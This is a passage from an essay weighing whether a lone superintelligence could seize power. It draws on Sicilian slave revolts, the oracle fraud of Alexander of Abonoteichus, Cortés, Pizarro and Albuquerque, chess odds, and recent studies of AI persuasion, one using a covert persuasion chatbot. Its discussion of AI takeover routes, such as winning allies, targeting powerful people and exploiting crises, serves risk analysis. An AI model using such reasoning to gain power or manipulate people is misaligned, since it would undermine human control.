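Eunus had 6,000 armed men within three days. Cleon joined him about a month into the revolt, and with 20,000 men they beat a Roman general who had 8,000. Diodorus says the rebels eventually numbered 200,000. That is probably a large exaggeration, but they did capture several cities and hold them for years. News of their success set off smaller revolts, of 150 slaves in Rome and more than a thousand near Athens. Officials quickly crushed both.

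In Sicily, the Roman commander Rupilius besieged Tauromenium until the starving rebels inside were eating each other, and a traitor let him in. Another traitor betrayed Enna, and Cleon died fighting outside it. Eunus fled with a bodyguard of a thousand, who killed one another when they saw that they could not escape. The Romans found him in a cave with his cook, his baker, his masseur and the man who entertained him at parties, and he died in prison.

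Diodorus wanted his readers to laugh at this, so he may have left out abilities that would have made Eunus look like a real king. His account still shows some of them. Eunus killed most of the free citizens of Enna but kept the armourers alive to make weapons. He also had slaves act out their revolts against their masters in plays staged outside a besieged city, just beyond the range of its missiles.

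Eunus's cleverness still explains much less than the slaves' anger does. *Florus on Eunus* reports that the fire trick brought him his first 2,000 men. He then broke open the prisons where landowners kept their chained field workers, and his army grew to more than 60,000. On those figures, the trick recruited about 3 per cent of the army, though these were the men who opened the prisons.

### Alexander of Abonoteichus

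The second prophet, Alexander, won followers without drawing on the anger of slaves. He came from a humble family in Abonoteichus, a small town on the Black Sea coast of what is now Turkey, and ran an oracle there from about AD 150 to 170. Nearly everything we know about him comes from *Alexander the False Prophet* by the satirist Lucian, who hated Alexander and believed that Alexander had tried to have him murdered. Coins, statues and inscriptions confirm that the oracle existed and was famous, but only Lucian explains how the tricks worked.

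Lucian describes Alexander as tall and handsome, with a clear, sweet voice and long hair that was partly false. He also says Alexander was quicker, more perceptive and better at learning than anyone else. Lucian was his enemy and had little reason to flatter him, though he may have wanted his villain to look formidable. As a boy, Alexander worked for a travelling quack who taught him about drugs and spells. He then toured the country with a partner, Cocconas, cheating rich people.

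The two men noticed that hope and fear rule people's lives, and that anyone who hopes or fears will pay to know the future. They decided to found an oracle, and argued about where. Cocconas wanted Chalcedon, a busy city opposite Byzantium. Alexander preferred his home town because the people there were rich and superstitious, and he won the argument. They then carried out the plan in stages:

- They buried bronze tablets in a temple at Chalcedon. The tablets announced that Asclepius, the god of healing, would soon move to Abonoteichus. (An entrant in the 2012 contest had the same idea, with aluminium.) When people found them, the news spread, and the town voted to build a temple.
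- Alexander came home in a purple and white tunic, carrying a curved sword and claiming descent from the hero Perseus. He chewed soapwort root to make himself foam at the mouth.
- At night he hid a newly hatched snake inside an empty goose egg, sealed it with wax, and buried it in the mud where workmen were digging the temple's foundations. In the morning he ran through the market in a gilded loincloth, led the crowd to the spot, scooped up the egg and broke it open.
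- He stayed at home for some days while crowds gathered. Then he received them in a dim room with a large, tame snake around his neck, which he had bought in Macedonia for a few coins. He hid its head under his arm and showed a linen one with a human face, whose mouth opened when he pulled on horsehairs. Visitors entered by one door, and the people behind them soon pushed them out through another.
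- He invited people to submit questions in sealed scrolls, and returned them with the seals apparently unbroken and the god's answers written on the outside. Lucian describes three ways of opening them, such as melting the wax from below with a hot needle.

Alexander charged a little over a drachma per answer, and Lucian puts his income at 70,000 or 80,000 drachmas a year. To earn that, he would have had to answer about 150 questions a day, too many for one man to unseal with a hot needle and answer. Either Lucian exaggerated or Alexander's success depended on his staff, which Lucian says included clerks, seal-makers, interpreters and men who travelled abroad to spread rumours. Some agents in Rome told him in advance what people there would ask.

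Alexander's greatest success was winning over Rutilianus, a former consul who sent messenger after messenger to the oracle and told everyone at court about it. The god advised him to marry Alexander's daughter, whose mother was supposedly the Moon, and he did so at about sixty. When Lucian later tried to prosecute Alexander, the provincial governor refused to act because he didn't want to offend Rutilianus. Alexander also kept any questions that would endanger the sender if revealed, such as those about politics, and used them for blackmail.

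His influence reached the army, if Lucian is right. The oracle encouraged a governor named Severianus to invade Armenia, where the Parthians destroyed his force and he died. Alexander replaced the prophecy in his records with one that advised against the invasion. Later, during Marcus Aurelius's war on the Danube, the oracle told the Romans to throw two lions into the river. The lions swam across, the enemy clubbed them to death, and the Romans then lost some 20,000 men.

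Nobody stopped Alexander before he died of an infected leg, not yet seventy, and his cult outlived him by at least a century. But he didn't persuade the followers of the philosopher Epicurus, who thought that the gods took no interest in human affairs. They assumed that the whole thing was a trick even when they couldn't work out how he did it. One of them challenged him in public over a false oracle that had led a man to have innocent slaves executed. Alexander told the crowd to stone the Epicurean, and they had begun when a leading citizen saved him.

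Alexander's rise owed far more to cleverness than Eunus's did. He chose the right town, controlled how long people could look at the snake, and used one convert to protect himself from the courts. A stranger with a superior mind could plausibly do all of this. Yet Alexander never commanded a soldier, while Eunus got an army and a crown with one crude trick. Eunus's followers wanted their masters dead, whereas Alexander's wanted health, money and news of the future, which they could get by paying him.

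### How persuasive AI is today

A superintelligence would presumably be a better talker than either man. Recent experiments give some idea of how much that could add, but they measure persuasion, and both prophets relied on manipulation. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, the Oxford researcher Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which offers people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them.

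*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a partner who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

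The AI shifted opinions by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. Every human group did worse than the AI, even though the best persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and the debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid research time.

| Human persuaders | Points they shifted opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
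| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

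The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and the accuracy of those claims hardly mattered.

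In Rome the newcomer would speak instead of typing. The AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, which a fluent speaker could say in roughly 13 minutes at 150 words a minute. Rival speakers could do the same, and Roman orators trained for years to talk at length from memory, so the newcomer would have to win by choosing better words. The tie at human speed suggests that the AI models of early 2026 were no better at this than coached champions. A superintelligence might be better, but no experiment has tested one.

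Adding claims also has diminishing returns. Tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, went with a gain of about four points. If each further tripling added the same amount, another four points would take 110 claims, or about eight a minute, which few listeners could follow.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked some of the same people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were no longer measurably more generous.

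All of these participants had agreed to the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion that people don't know is happening. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation by 21.

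The covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, while a courtier can steer the conversation at dinner, so the small effect may partly reflect a lack of opportunities. Still, the result suggests that the newcomer would do better to get one proper hearing than to drop hints to powerful people over the years. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects in studies have no visible counterpart in real politics, even though every campaign can now use these systems.

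### From an opinion to an army

Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a very small sacrifice and agreeing with a policy requires none, whereas Eunus's followers risked torture and death. No ethical experiment can measure how well an AI would recruit rebels, but there is some evidence on the first step, which is getting people to move from holding an opinion to taking a small action.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the larger of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by almost 20 percentage points. The researchers found no correlation between the effects on opinions and the effects on signing. For example, supplying facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get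 people to sign, although it still worked. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who didn't support the cause, and got signatures mainly from those who already did.

Eunus did the same thing on a much more dangerous scale. Damophilus's slaves already wanted to kill him and asked Eunus only whether the gods approved. A persuader like this finds people who already agree and gets them to act.

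The sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model (1978) helps explain why this can matter so much. Imagine a hundred slaves who all hate their master. The first will revolt alone, the second will join if one other person has, the third if two others have, and so on. All hundred revolt. Now suppose that the second slave is slightly more cautious and waits for two others. The slaves are almost exactly as angry as before, but only the first one revolts, and the master has him killed.

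In this situation, a few words can make a big difference. A prophet who tells all the slaves that the goddess wants them to attack tonight gives each one a reason to expect the others to come. The oaths at Enna did the same, and once the slaves had killed their masters, they could expect no mercy if they went home. The same speech has no effect where people have little grievance or a lot to lose, because hardly anyone there is willing to go first or second.

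A Roman soldier had regular pay to lose, and if he survived his years of service he could expect a retirement grant worth about thirteen years' pay. He also had grievances that a good speaker could use. Tacitus describes how a common soldier named Percennius stirred up three legions on the Danube in AD 14, just after Augustus died. Percennius had once led hired applauders in the theatre and knew how to excite a crowd. In the evenings he talked to the men about their low pay, their floggings, and the old men still serving after thirty or forty years. They mutinied and killed one of their centurions. After the new emperor's son, Drusus, arrived, an eclipse of the moon frightened the soldiers, and he sent officers they trusted from tent to tent to win them back. He had Percennius killed, and the mutiny collapsed.

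The newcomer would have known about the eclipse. But Percennius's legions wanted better conditions, and nobody suggested making him emperor. When the legions on the Rhine mutinied at about the same time, some soldiers offered to make Germanicus, the emperor's nephew and adopted son, emperor instead, but he refused.

Rome also reacted quickly to prophets who gathered crowds. In about AD 45 a man named Theudas led a large crowd to the river Jordan and promised to part the water. According to the Jewish historian Josephus, the governor sent cavalry, who killed many of them and brought Theudas's head back to Jerusalem. Alexander probably lasted so long because he asked his followers for money but never tried to raise an army.

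### One voice at a time

An AI today can hold millions of conversations at once, but the newcomer has only one voice. In Philadelphia, Benjamin Franklin once walked backwards away from George Whitefield, a preacher with an exceptional voice, until he could no longer hear him. He calculated that Whitefield could reach more than 30,000 people in the open air. Speaking to a crowd of 5,000 every day, the newcomer would need about 25 years to address 45 million people once. If the effects faded as they did in the experiments, most of the effect on the first crowds would be gone within a year.

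Private conversations are even slower. At thirty a day, each lasting 14 minutes, the newcomer would need about 27 years to talk to every soldier in the army, but only twenty days to talk to all 600 senators. So superhuman persuasion would be most useful on a small number of powerful people, as long as they were willing to listen.

To reach anyone else, the newcomer would need other people to repeat the message, which favours a different kind of message from the one that worked best in the AI experiments. Most Romans couldn't read, and a listener who heard 37 facts in the forum would probably remember two or three by the time he got home. A story about a snake with a human face is easy to remember and repeat. Lucian suspected that people who brought the news from Abonoteichus embellished it by claiming to have seen the god's birth and later touched him. Slow travel helped too, because a man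 who heard the story in Thrace couldn't easily check it. But it also meant that Alexander had to trust agents hundreds of miles away, any of whom could have exposed him.

In a human body, the newcomer would also lose one advantage that AI has. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed everyday questions, such as the best time of day to exercise, with what they thought was either an AI or another person. An AI wrote the replies in both cases. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and so were persuaded more. A Roman would see the newcomer as a man and argue with him. Perhaps a prophet could avoid this, since few believers try to change a god's mind about a prophecy.

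Speaking for a god also makes it easier to get a hearing. A penniless foreigner who knocked at a senator's door in Rome would probably not get past the slave who answered it. Alexander avoided this problem because Rutilianus wrote to him first.

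## Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque: small forces that overthrew large states

Unlike Eunus and Alexander, the Spanish conquistador Hernán Cortés brought down a state. When Kruel asked in 2012 whether a hundred experts could wipe away the Roman Empire, a commenter under *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* replied, "Imagine a group of 530 Spaniards..." Cortés landed in Mexico with about that many men in 1519, only two years after Spaniards had begun to explore the country, and by 1521 he held the Aztec capital.

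Kruel answered that the Spanish took more than 170 years to gain full control of the Maya lands to the east, even with tens of thousands of Maya warriors on their side. He was right about the timing, since the last independent Maya kingdom fell in 1697. But another reader accused him of changing the question, from destroying an empire to pacifying its neighbours as well. The first commenter admitted to making an unfair remark, and suggested that a better comparison might be one Spaniard with smallpox against all the peoples of the region.

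### Kokotajlo's claim

Eight years later, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo built a full argument on the same example and two others in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). He was arguing against a simple picture of takeover, which he describes in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk from the same year. In that picture, an AI starts out in one laboratory with very little money, so it would need godlike abilities to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

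| Leader | Dates | Force | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | 1519–21 | About 500 men at the landing, 13 horses, a few cannon | The Aztec empire, with several million people |
| Francisco Pizarro | From 1532 | 168 men, 62 of them on horses, and a few guns | The Inca empire, which was larger still |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | 1506–15 | Usually about 1,000 men, with warships | Port cities from the Persian Gulf to Malaya |

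Kokotajlo concludes from these cases that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world with only a modest lead in technology and cunning, even when it knows little about the place it is invading and its leaders are fighting each other. When a reader challenged him, he said such a force can take over a region with 10,000 times as many people. For Cortés's 500 men, that means five million people, a plausible figure for the Aztec empire. An AI might therefore not need the advanced nanotechnology that Kruel thought it would.

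Kokotajlo admitted that he had not studied the history in detail. After Matthew Barnett and other readers objected that he had neglected disease, he added that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption". He later read three long history books and withdrew that qualification.

### How Tenochtitlan fell

The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, stood on an island in a lake where Mexico City is now. Its people, the Mexica, collected tribute from many other towns but mostly left the local rulers in place. Many of the empire's subjects resented it and could still raise their own armies.

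Cortés's licence from the governor of Cuba allowed him to explore and bring back captives, but not to conquer the Aztec empire. Early on, he was lucky to find a shipwrecked Spaniard on the coast who had learned Maya. After he beat a Maya army, its leaders gave him a group of enslaved women. One of them, Malintzin, spoke both Maya and the language of the Aztecs. With these two interpreting, Cortés could negotiate, and he soon heard how much the coastal towns hated paying tribute to the Aztecs.

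Weapons mattered most in September 1519, when the Spaniards entered Tlaxcala, a state that the Aztecs had surrounded but never absorbed. The Tlaxcalans attacked in force. Steel, crossbows and horses kept the Spaniards alive through several battles, but the Spaniards could not have held out for long. The leaders of Tlaxcala then decided that the Spaniards would be more useful as allies.

In November the emperor Moctezuma received Cortés in Tenochtitlan, a city of perhaps 200,000 people. Within about a week Cortés took him hostage, and he gave orders through the emperor for the next half year. This is Cortés's own account, and he may have exaggerated his control because he was writing to persuade the king of Spain to forgive his disobedience.

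In the spring of 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés. Cortés marched to the coast with fewer than 300 Spaniards, surprised Narváez's force of about 900 at night, and recruited the survivors. While he was away, his deputy massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and Tenochtitlan rose against the Spaniards. Moctezuma, whom Cortés had held hostage, died in the fighting; Spanish and native accounts each blame the other side. On the night of 30 June the Spaniards broke out along a causeway and lost at least 800 men, along with several thousand Tlaxcalan allies.

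The survivors fled to Tlaxcala, and the Mexica tried to unite the surrounding peoples against them. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa 1995) describes how a Tlaxcalan ruler, Maxixcatzin, persuaded his people to stay loyal to Cortés. If he had failed, the Spaniards would very likely have died there, and Cortés could have done little to prevent it.

Smallpox had arrived on the coast with Narváez's fleet and spread slowly inland, reaching Tenochtitlan in September or October 1520, after the Mexica had driven the Spaniards out. It killed Cuitlahuac, the new emperor who had beaten them, after a reign of eighty days. It also killed Maxixcatzin and many of Cuitlahuac's veteran soldiers. New Aztec rulers usually raided subject towns to establish their authority, but Cuitlahuac's young successor, Cuauhtémoc, had no time for that. Cortés won the towns over one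 by one, often by diplomacy. He reported that many chiefs were dying and that people asked him to choose replacements.

The final siege began in May 1521. Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards, 86 horses, 16 cannon, and between 50,000 and 200,000 native allies. He also had 13 sailing boats, which a shipwright in his company had designed and porters had carried in pieces over the mountains. The boats stopped food from reaching the island. Few men could fight at once on the narrow causeways, so the Mexica lost much of the advantage of their numbers, as Lanchester's linear law would predict.

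Even then Cortés nearly lost. On 30 June the Mexica ambushed his men and took dozens of prisoners for sacrifice. They also seized Cortés, and might have killed him on the spot if they had not wanted him alive, but a soldier cut him free. Mexica priests then foretold that the Spaniards would all be dead within days, and many of Cortés's allies went home. They came back when the prophecy failed. The city fell on 13 August.

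### Pizarro in Peru

Pizarro used much the same plan. Kokotajlo reports in a follow-up post, *predictions questions about conquistadors*, that Pizarro had talked to Cortés beforehand, while the Incas had heard nothing of what had happened in Mexico.

An epidemic had killed the Inca emperor a few years before Pizarro's arrival, and two of his sons had fought a civil war. The winner, Atahualpa, agreed to meet Pizarro in the town of Cajamarca in November 1532. He left his army outside the town and came with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. The Spaniards hid around the square, then attacked with guns and horses and captured him. His generals held back for fear of getting him killed.

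Pizarro collected a huge ransom, executed Atahualpa anyway, and took the capital, Cusco, with help from Incas from the losing side of the civil war. In 1536 Manco, whom he had installed as emperor, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake the city. The last Inca stronghold fell in 1572.

Pizarro didn't need exceptional intelligence to repeat a tactic that had worked for Cortés thirteen years earlier. A reader of Kokotajlo's talk pointed out that Pizarro couldn't read. He relied on knowledge passed on by word of mouth.

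### Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean

Barnett's objection about disease does not apply to Albuquerque, who fought peoples that had lived with smallpox for centuries. They also had steel, horses and guns, and in several battles they had more cannon than he did. Portugal, a poor country of little more than a million people, planned to seize the ports that controlled the Indian Ocean trade, and Albuquerque took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511.

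Albuquerque had not completed the plan by 1513, although Kokotajlo writes that he had. That year he failed to take Aden, the port that guards the entrance to the Red Sea, when his men's scaling ladders broke. He did not secure Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515. Still, he accomplished a great deal with a thousand men.

Albuquerque also attempted something easier than conquering an empire. A fleet can choose which port to attack, concentrate there, and sail away if the attack fails. Albuquerque lost Goa to a counter-attack within months of first taking it, waited on his ships, and retook it the same year. The largest state he overthrew was the sultanate of Malacca, which was essentially one rich city. The great inland powers of India remained far stronger than the Portuguese, who never came close to conquering them. His career shows that a small force can seize valuable places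 without the help of an epidemic, but it is much weaker evidence that such a force could have taken Mexico without one.

### Disease, allies or cunning

Barnett argued that most historians consider disease the main cause of the American conquests. Kokotajlo replied that Albuquerque's conquests did not depend on disease, and that even if disease cut the American empires' strength by 90 per cent, a small force could still beat one 1,000 times its size instead of 10,000. Barnett thought disease may weaken a society far more than tenfold, because a society that loses most of its people also loses its chain of command, and the survivors are ill, hungry or nursing their families.

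The figure of 90 per cent describes the fall in population over about a century of repeated epidemics, so it is the wrong one for this war. For the epidemic of 1520 alone, McCaa rejects both the old claim that half the people died and a newer one, by the historian Francis Brooks, that the outbreak was mild. He treats a fifth, a quarter and a third as possible. If a third died and strength depends only on numbers, Kokotajlo's 10,000 falls to about 6,700. This hardly affects his argument, especially since the disease also killed Cortés's allies.

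But Barnett was right that the number of deaths isn't all that mattered. McCaa lists many rulers who died in 1520, and each death left a vacancy that Cortés could help to fill. The epidemic also struck just after Cortés had lost most of his men, and his enemies spent the following months burying their dead. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo judges that Cortés would have had a better than 10 per cent chance without smallpox, and possibly a better than even one, because he had already controlled the capital for months before the disease arrived. That seems fair, but at a 10 per cent chance, nine in ten such expeditions would fail.

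Historians now put much more weight on the native allies. In Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021), the archaeologist David Carballo argues that the conquest would have been impossible without them. Besides tens of thousands of experienced warriors, the Tlaxcalans supplied food, shelter and knowledge of how the Aztecs fought. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, goes further and says that native people saw the war as a civil war of their own, in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. (A review by Times Higher Education complains that some of the myths Restall attacks are straw men that few people still believe.)

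Kokotajlo doesn't deny any of this. His talk describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which a leader wins one fight, gains allies, and uses them in the next. People join the claimant they expect others to join, much like the slaves in Granovetter's model. On this view, explaining the conquest includes explaining why the allies ended up following Cortés, when a local ruler could have used the Spaniards and then got rid of them.

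In 2020 Kokotajlo attributed these conquests partly to cunning, meaning skill in strategy and diplomacy. Restall rejects that explanation, according to the Native American news outlet ICT. The Aztecs were accomplished diplomats who knew all about ruthless politics, and he attributes their defeat to disease, local rivalries and Spanish steel. To check his own explanation, Kokotajlo wrote down his predictions and his confidence in each before reading a long nineteenth-century history of the conquests. He was 65 per cent confident that the Aztecs would turn out to be worse at diplomacy, but afterwards he marked the result "unclear". He found clear support for his prediction that they knew less about Spanish weapons than the Spaniards knew about theirs. The Aztecs had to learn about cannon, cavalry and fighting at night by losing battles, and they never quite mastered the long pikes that could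 have stopped the horses.

The Spaniards' small numbers may also have made them attractive allies. Carballo explains that a victorious city in central Mexico normally took tribute and left its subjects to run their own affairs. The Tlaxcalans had no reason to expect anything different from a few hundred foreigners, who looked much less dangerous than a neighbouring state with a large army. Cicero similarly underestimated the 18-year-old Octavian. The Tlaxcalans did quite well from the alliance for some decades, since Spain let them largely govern themselves. But more Spaniards kept arriving by ship, and new epidemics killed the people who might have driven them out.

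### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo considers whether he might have picked only the successes. He replies that three great conquests within thirty years by people from one small corner of Europe can hardly be a coincidence, and that he had never heard of Albuquerque until he guessed that a third case must exist and looked for it. That is a reasonable way to test a hunch, but a search for conquerors will not turn up the expeditions that failed.

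Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten in 1520, failed in Florida with a force comparable to the one Cortés had first brought to Mexico. He landed in April 1528 with about 400 men and 40 horses, more than twice as many horses as Cortés had brought. He sent his ships along the coast, marched inland with 300 men in search of gold, and never saw the ships again. The Apalachee, whose archers could shoot through Spanish armour, harassed him constantly. His men ate their horses, melted down their stirrups to make nails, and put to sea in five homemade boats. Most of the boats were lost, along with Narváez, and only four of the 300 men reached Mexico.

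He was one of several.

| Expedition | Force | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hernández de Córdoba, Yucatán, 1517 | About 110 | Maya warriors killed about half; the leader died of his wounds |
| Ponce de León, Florida, 1521 | About 200 | Driven off; the leader died of an arrow wound |
| Vázquez de Ayllón, the coast north of Florida, 1526 | About 600 | About 150 survived; the leader died |
| Narváez, Florida, 1528 | About 400 | Four of the 300 who marched inland reached Mexico |
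| De Soto, from Florida to the Mississippi, 1539–43 | Over 600 | About half survived; the leader died |

Pizarro himself had led two earlier voyages down the Pacific coast, in which hunger and disease killed many of his men.

If a dozen expeditions each had only a 15 per cent chance of toppling a state, there would still be a 56 per cent chance that two or more succeeded. Two famous conquests are therefore compatible with quite poor odds for each leader. This calculation is only an illustration, because Pizarro learned from Cortés and most of the failures happened where there was no empire to topple. Kokotajlo makes the latter point in reply to a question about failed conquistadors, and guesses that half a dozen to a dozen parties wandered around the Americas, found little, and died.

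Narváez had no state like Tlaxcala to ally with. He also had no emperor to kidnap, because no one ruled the whole region, and the peoples he met had no central store of food or gold. A clever commander would have turned back sooner, but it is hard to see how he could have conquered anything.

### What the conquests measure

Nobody has shown that the Spaniards were more intelligent, in the narrow sense, than the Aztecs or the Incas. We can therefore treat the conquests as contests between people of roughly equal intelligence who differed in nearly everything else. The Spaniards started with better resources, including steel, horses and several hundred comrades. They had inherited knowledge of ships, sieges and what happened when earlier Spaniards seized chiefs in the Caribbean. By chance, they also had some immunity to smallpox.

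Kokotajlo anticipates this objection and suggests that an AI's intelligence might substitute for the experience the Spaniards had. He is partly right. A very good reasoner with no experience could think of kidnapping an emperor. It could not know from reasoning alone whether the emperor's guards would storm the building or wait for orders, but it could ask about earlier kidnappings or try the method on a minor chief first. It would learn faster than Cortés did, but it would still have to survive its mistakes while learning.

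He also argues that if the Spaniards had no advantage in cunning, his conclusion is even stronger, since they won without one. This supports the claim that small forces can conquer large states, but it weakens the case that *intelligence* can conquer them. The less the Spaniards' success depended on intelligence, the less we can learn from it about a mind whose only advantage is intelligence.

Kokotajlo tries to separate the effect of the men from that of their equipment by imagining that Cortés gave all his gear to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it, and left. He doubts that they would have taken over Mexico. But if the 500 were Tlaxcalans, they would have had the support of a state and its army from the first day. They might have done rather well, unless the neighbouring towns feared Tlaxcala more than the Spaniards.

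The essay also says that the conquests were more or less complete without support from home. Spain itself sent little support, but Spaniards kept arriving from the Caribbean. Cortés landed with about 500 men, gained at most 900 from Narváez, and lost at least 800 in the retreat from Tenochtitlan, which leaves 600. He began the siege with about 1,000, so some 400 more must have come by sea. The ships also brought horses and gunpowder, although his men once had to climb a volcano for sulphur to make their own gunpowder.

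The newcomer in Rome would have none of these things. Álvar Núñez Cabeza de Vaca, a member of the Narváez expedition, ended up in that position when he washed up on the coast of Texas in November 1528 with no weapons or goods and, before long, no clothes. The local people took him in and later made him dig roots for them. He escaped and became a trader, carrying seashells inland and bringing back hides and flint. He could cross the borders between local peoples because he was a stranger with no side in their wars. After several years he set out for Mexico with three other survivors, and they gained a reputation as healers by praying over the sick. By his own account, three or four thousand people sometimes walked with them from village to village.

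He took about seven years to go from the beach to having a crowd of followers. In 1536 he met a party of Spanish slave-hunters who wanted to seize them. He argued angrily with the slave-hunters, but he had no soldiers and could not stop them from raiding the country after he left.

### Aztecs, Incas and Romans

Lakeman (2020), in *Polygamy, Human Sacrifices, and Steel*, lists rough analogies between the Aztecs and ancient Rome, and thinks the Aztecs were about as developed as other ancient civilisations. Their weapons, however, were well behind Rome's. Aztec warriors carried wooden clubs edged with obsidian, which cuts well but breaks against steel, and the Incas used bronze and stone. Roman soldiers had iron swords and mail, fought cavalry regularly, and built warships and siege engines. Cortés's guns would have been new to them, unlike his swords and horses.

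An invader could not count on disease either. Rome shared the same pool of infections as the rest of Europe, Asia and North Africa. An epidemic, probably smallpox, did reach the empire in AD 165 and may have killed a tenth of its people. Germanic tribes crossed the Danube and got as far as Italy, but the Romans drove them out.

A reader of Kokotajlo's follow-up pointed out that the Maya held out so long because they had no single ruler whose capture would end the war. The Roman Empire, like Peru, had one ruler, but the Romans did not treat a captive emperor as the Incas treated Atahualpa. When the Persian king Shapur captured the emperor Valerian in battle in AD 260, Valerian's son Gallienus, who was already joint emperor, continued to rule. Valerian died a prisoner without giving Shapur control of any legions.

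Hannibal, one of history's most talented generals, had tried to break up Rome's alliances with a far larger army than Cortés's. After his victory at Cannae, much of southern Italy joined him, but the Latin cities around Rome did not, and in fifteen years he never took Rome itself. By AD 1 all of Italy had Roman citizenship, so an invader would have had even less to offer potential allies there.

A newcomer had a better chance of finding allies in the provinces. In AD 6 the peoples of Pannonia and Dalmatia, between the Danube and the Adriatic, rose against Rome. According to Suetonius, it was the most serious foreign war since those with Carthage, and Tiberius needed fifteen legions and three years to win it. Someone who arrived in AD 1 would therefore have had a possible ally within five years, as Cortés had in the Tlaxcalans, with warriors who had served beside the Romans and knew how they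 fought. But the rebels already had leaders and no obvious need for another. The Tlaxcalans wanted Cortés as an ally because he and his men had survived their full-scale attacks, which would be hard for one person to do.

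## Chess with pieces removed: how much material a better player can give away

Chess players can test whether material or skill matters more by removing pieces or changing who plays, and they can repeat the game as often as they like. This kind of test is impossible for the conquest of Mexico, which nobody can rerun with half as many Spaniards or a less intelligent Cortés.

For centuries, strong chess players have given weaker opponents a chance by starting without a piece, which is called playing at odds. At knight odds the stronger player starts without one knight, and at queen odds without the queen. Beginners learn rough values for the pieces, with a pawn worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and the queen 9. Each side starts with 39 points, not counting the king, which neither side can play without.

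Skill has a scale as well. Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, turn the gap between two players into a predicted score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half. If *D* is the opponent's rating minus the player's own, the expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

Suppose a casual player rated 1,100 meets a master rated 2,200. The rating difference, *D*, is 1,100, which divided by 400 gives 2.75, and 10 to the power of 2.75 is about 562, so the casual player can expect one point in 563 games. Against the engine Stockfish 14, rated about 3,549, the same calculation gives one point in 1.3 million games. The formula is only a rough guide for gaps this large, since nobody has tested it over that many games.

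### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal used both scales to find out how much material would make up for a gap like that. The blogger, rated about 1,100, played Stockfish 14 with different pieces missing from Stockfish's side.

| Stockfish played without | titotal's results | Rating needed for the same score with no pieces missing |
|---|---|---|
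| A knight | Lost every game | No estimate |
| A rook | About 20 losses before the first draw, then about 30 more games before the first win | 2,750 |
| Two bishops | Two wins and two losses | 3,549 |
| The queen | Nine wins and one loss | 3,900 |

By this reckoning the missing queen was worth about 2,800 rating points to titotal. Magnus Carlsen, at 2,853, was only about 1,750 points better than titotal. (The figure for the rook is slightly low, because one win in 50 games against Stockfish corresponds to about 2,870.)

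titotal's method was to avoid gross blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. At queen odds the human starts with 39 points against 30, or 30 per cent more. Once all the knights and bishops are gone, the human has 27 against 18, or 50 per cent more, and the engine has fewer pieces with which to set up anything nasty.

By the usual piece values, a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops, but rook odds were far harder for titotal than two-bishop odds. A rook starts the game shut in a corner, so at first titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms, and the lead had usually gone by the time the extra rook got out. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the American grandmaster Larry Kaufman gives better values for the starting position: 3 for a knight, 3.5 for a bishop, 4 for a rook and 8 for the queen. Two bishops are then worth 7, close to a queen, which fits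 titotal's results.

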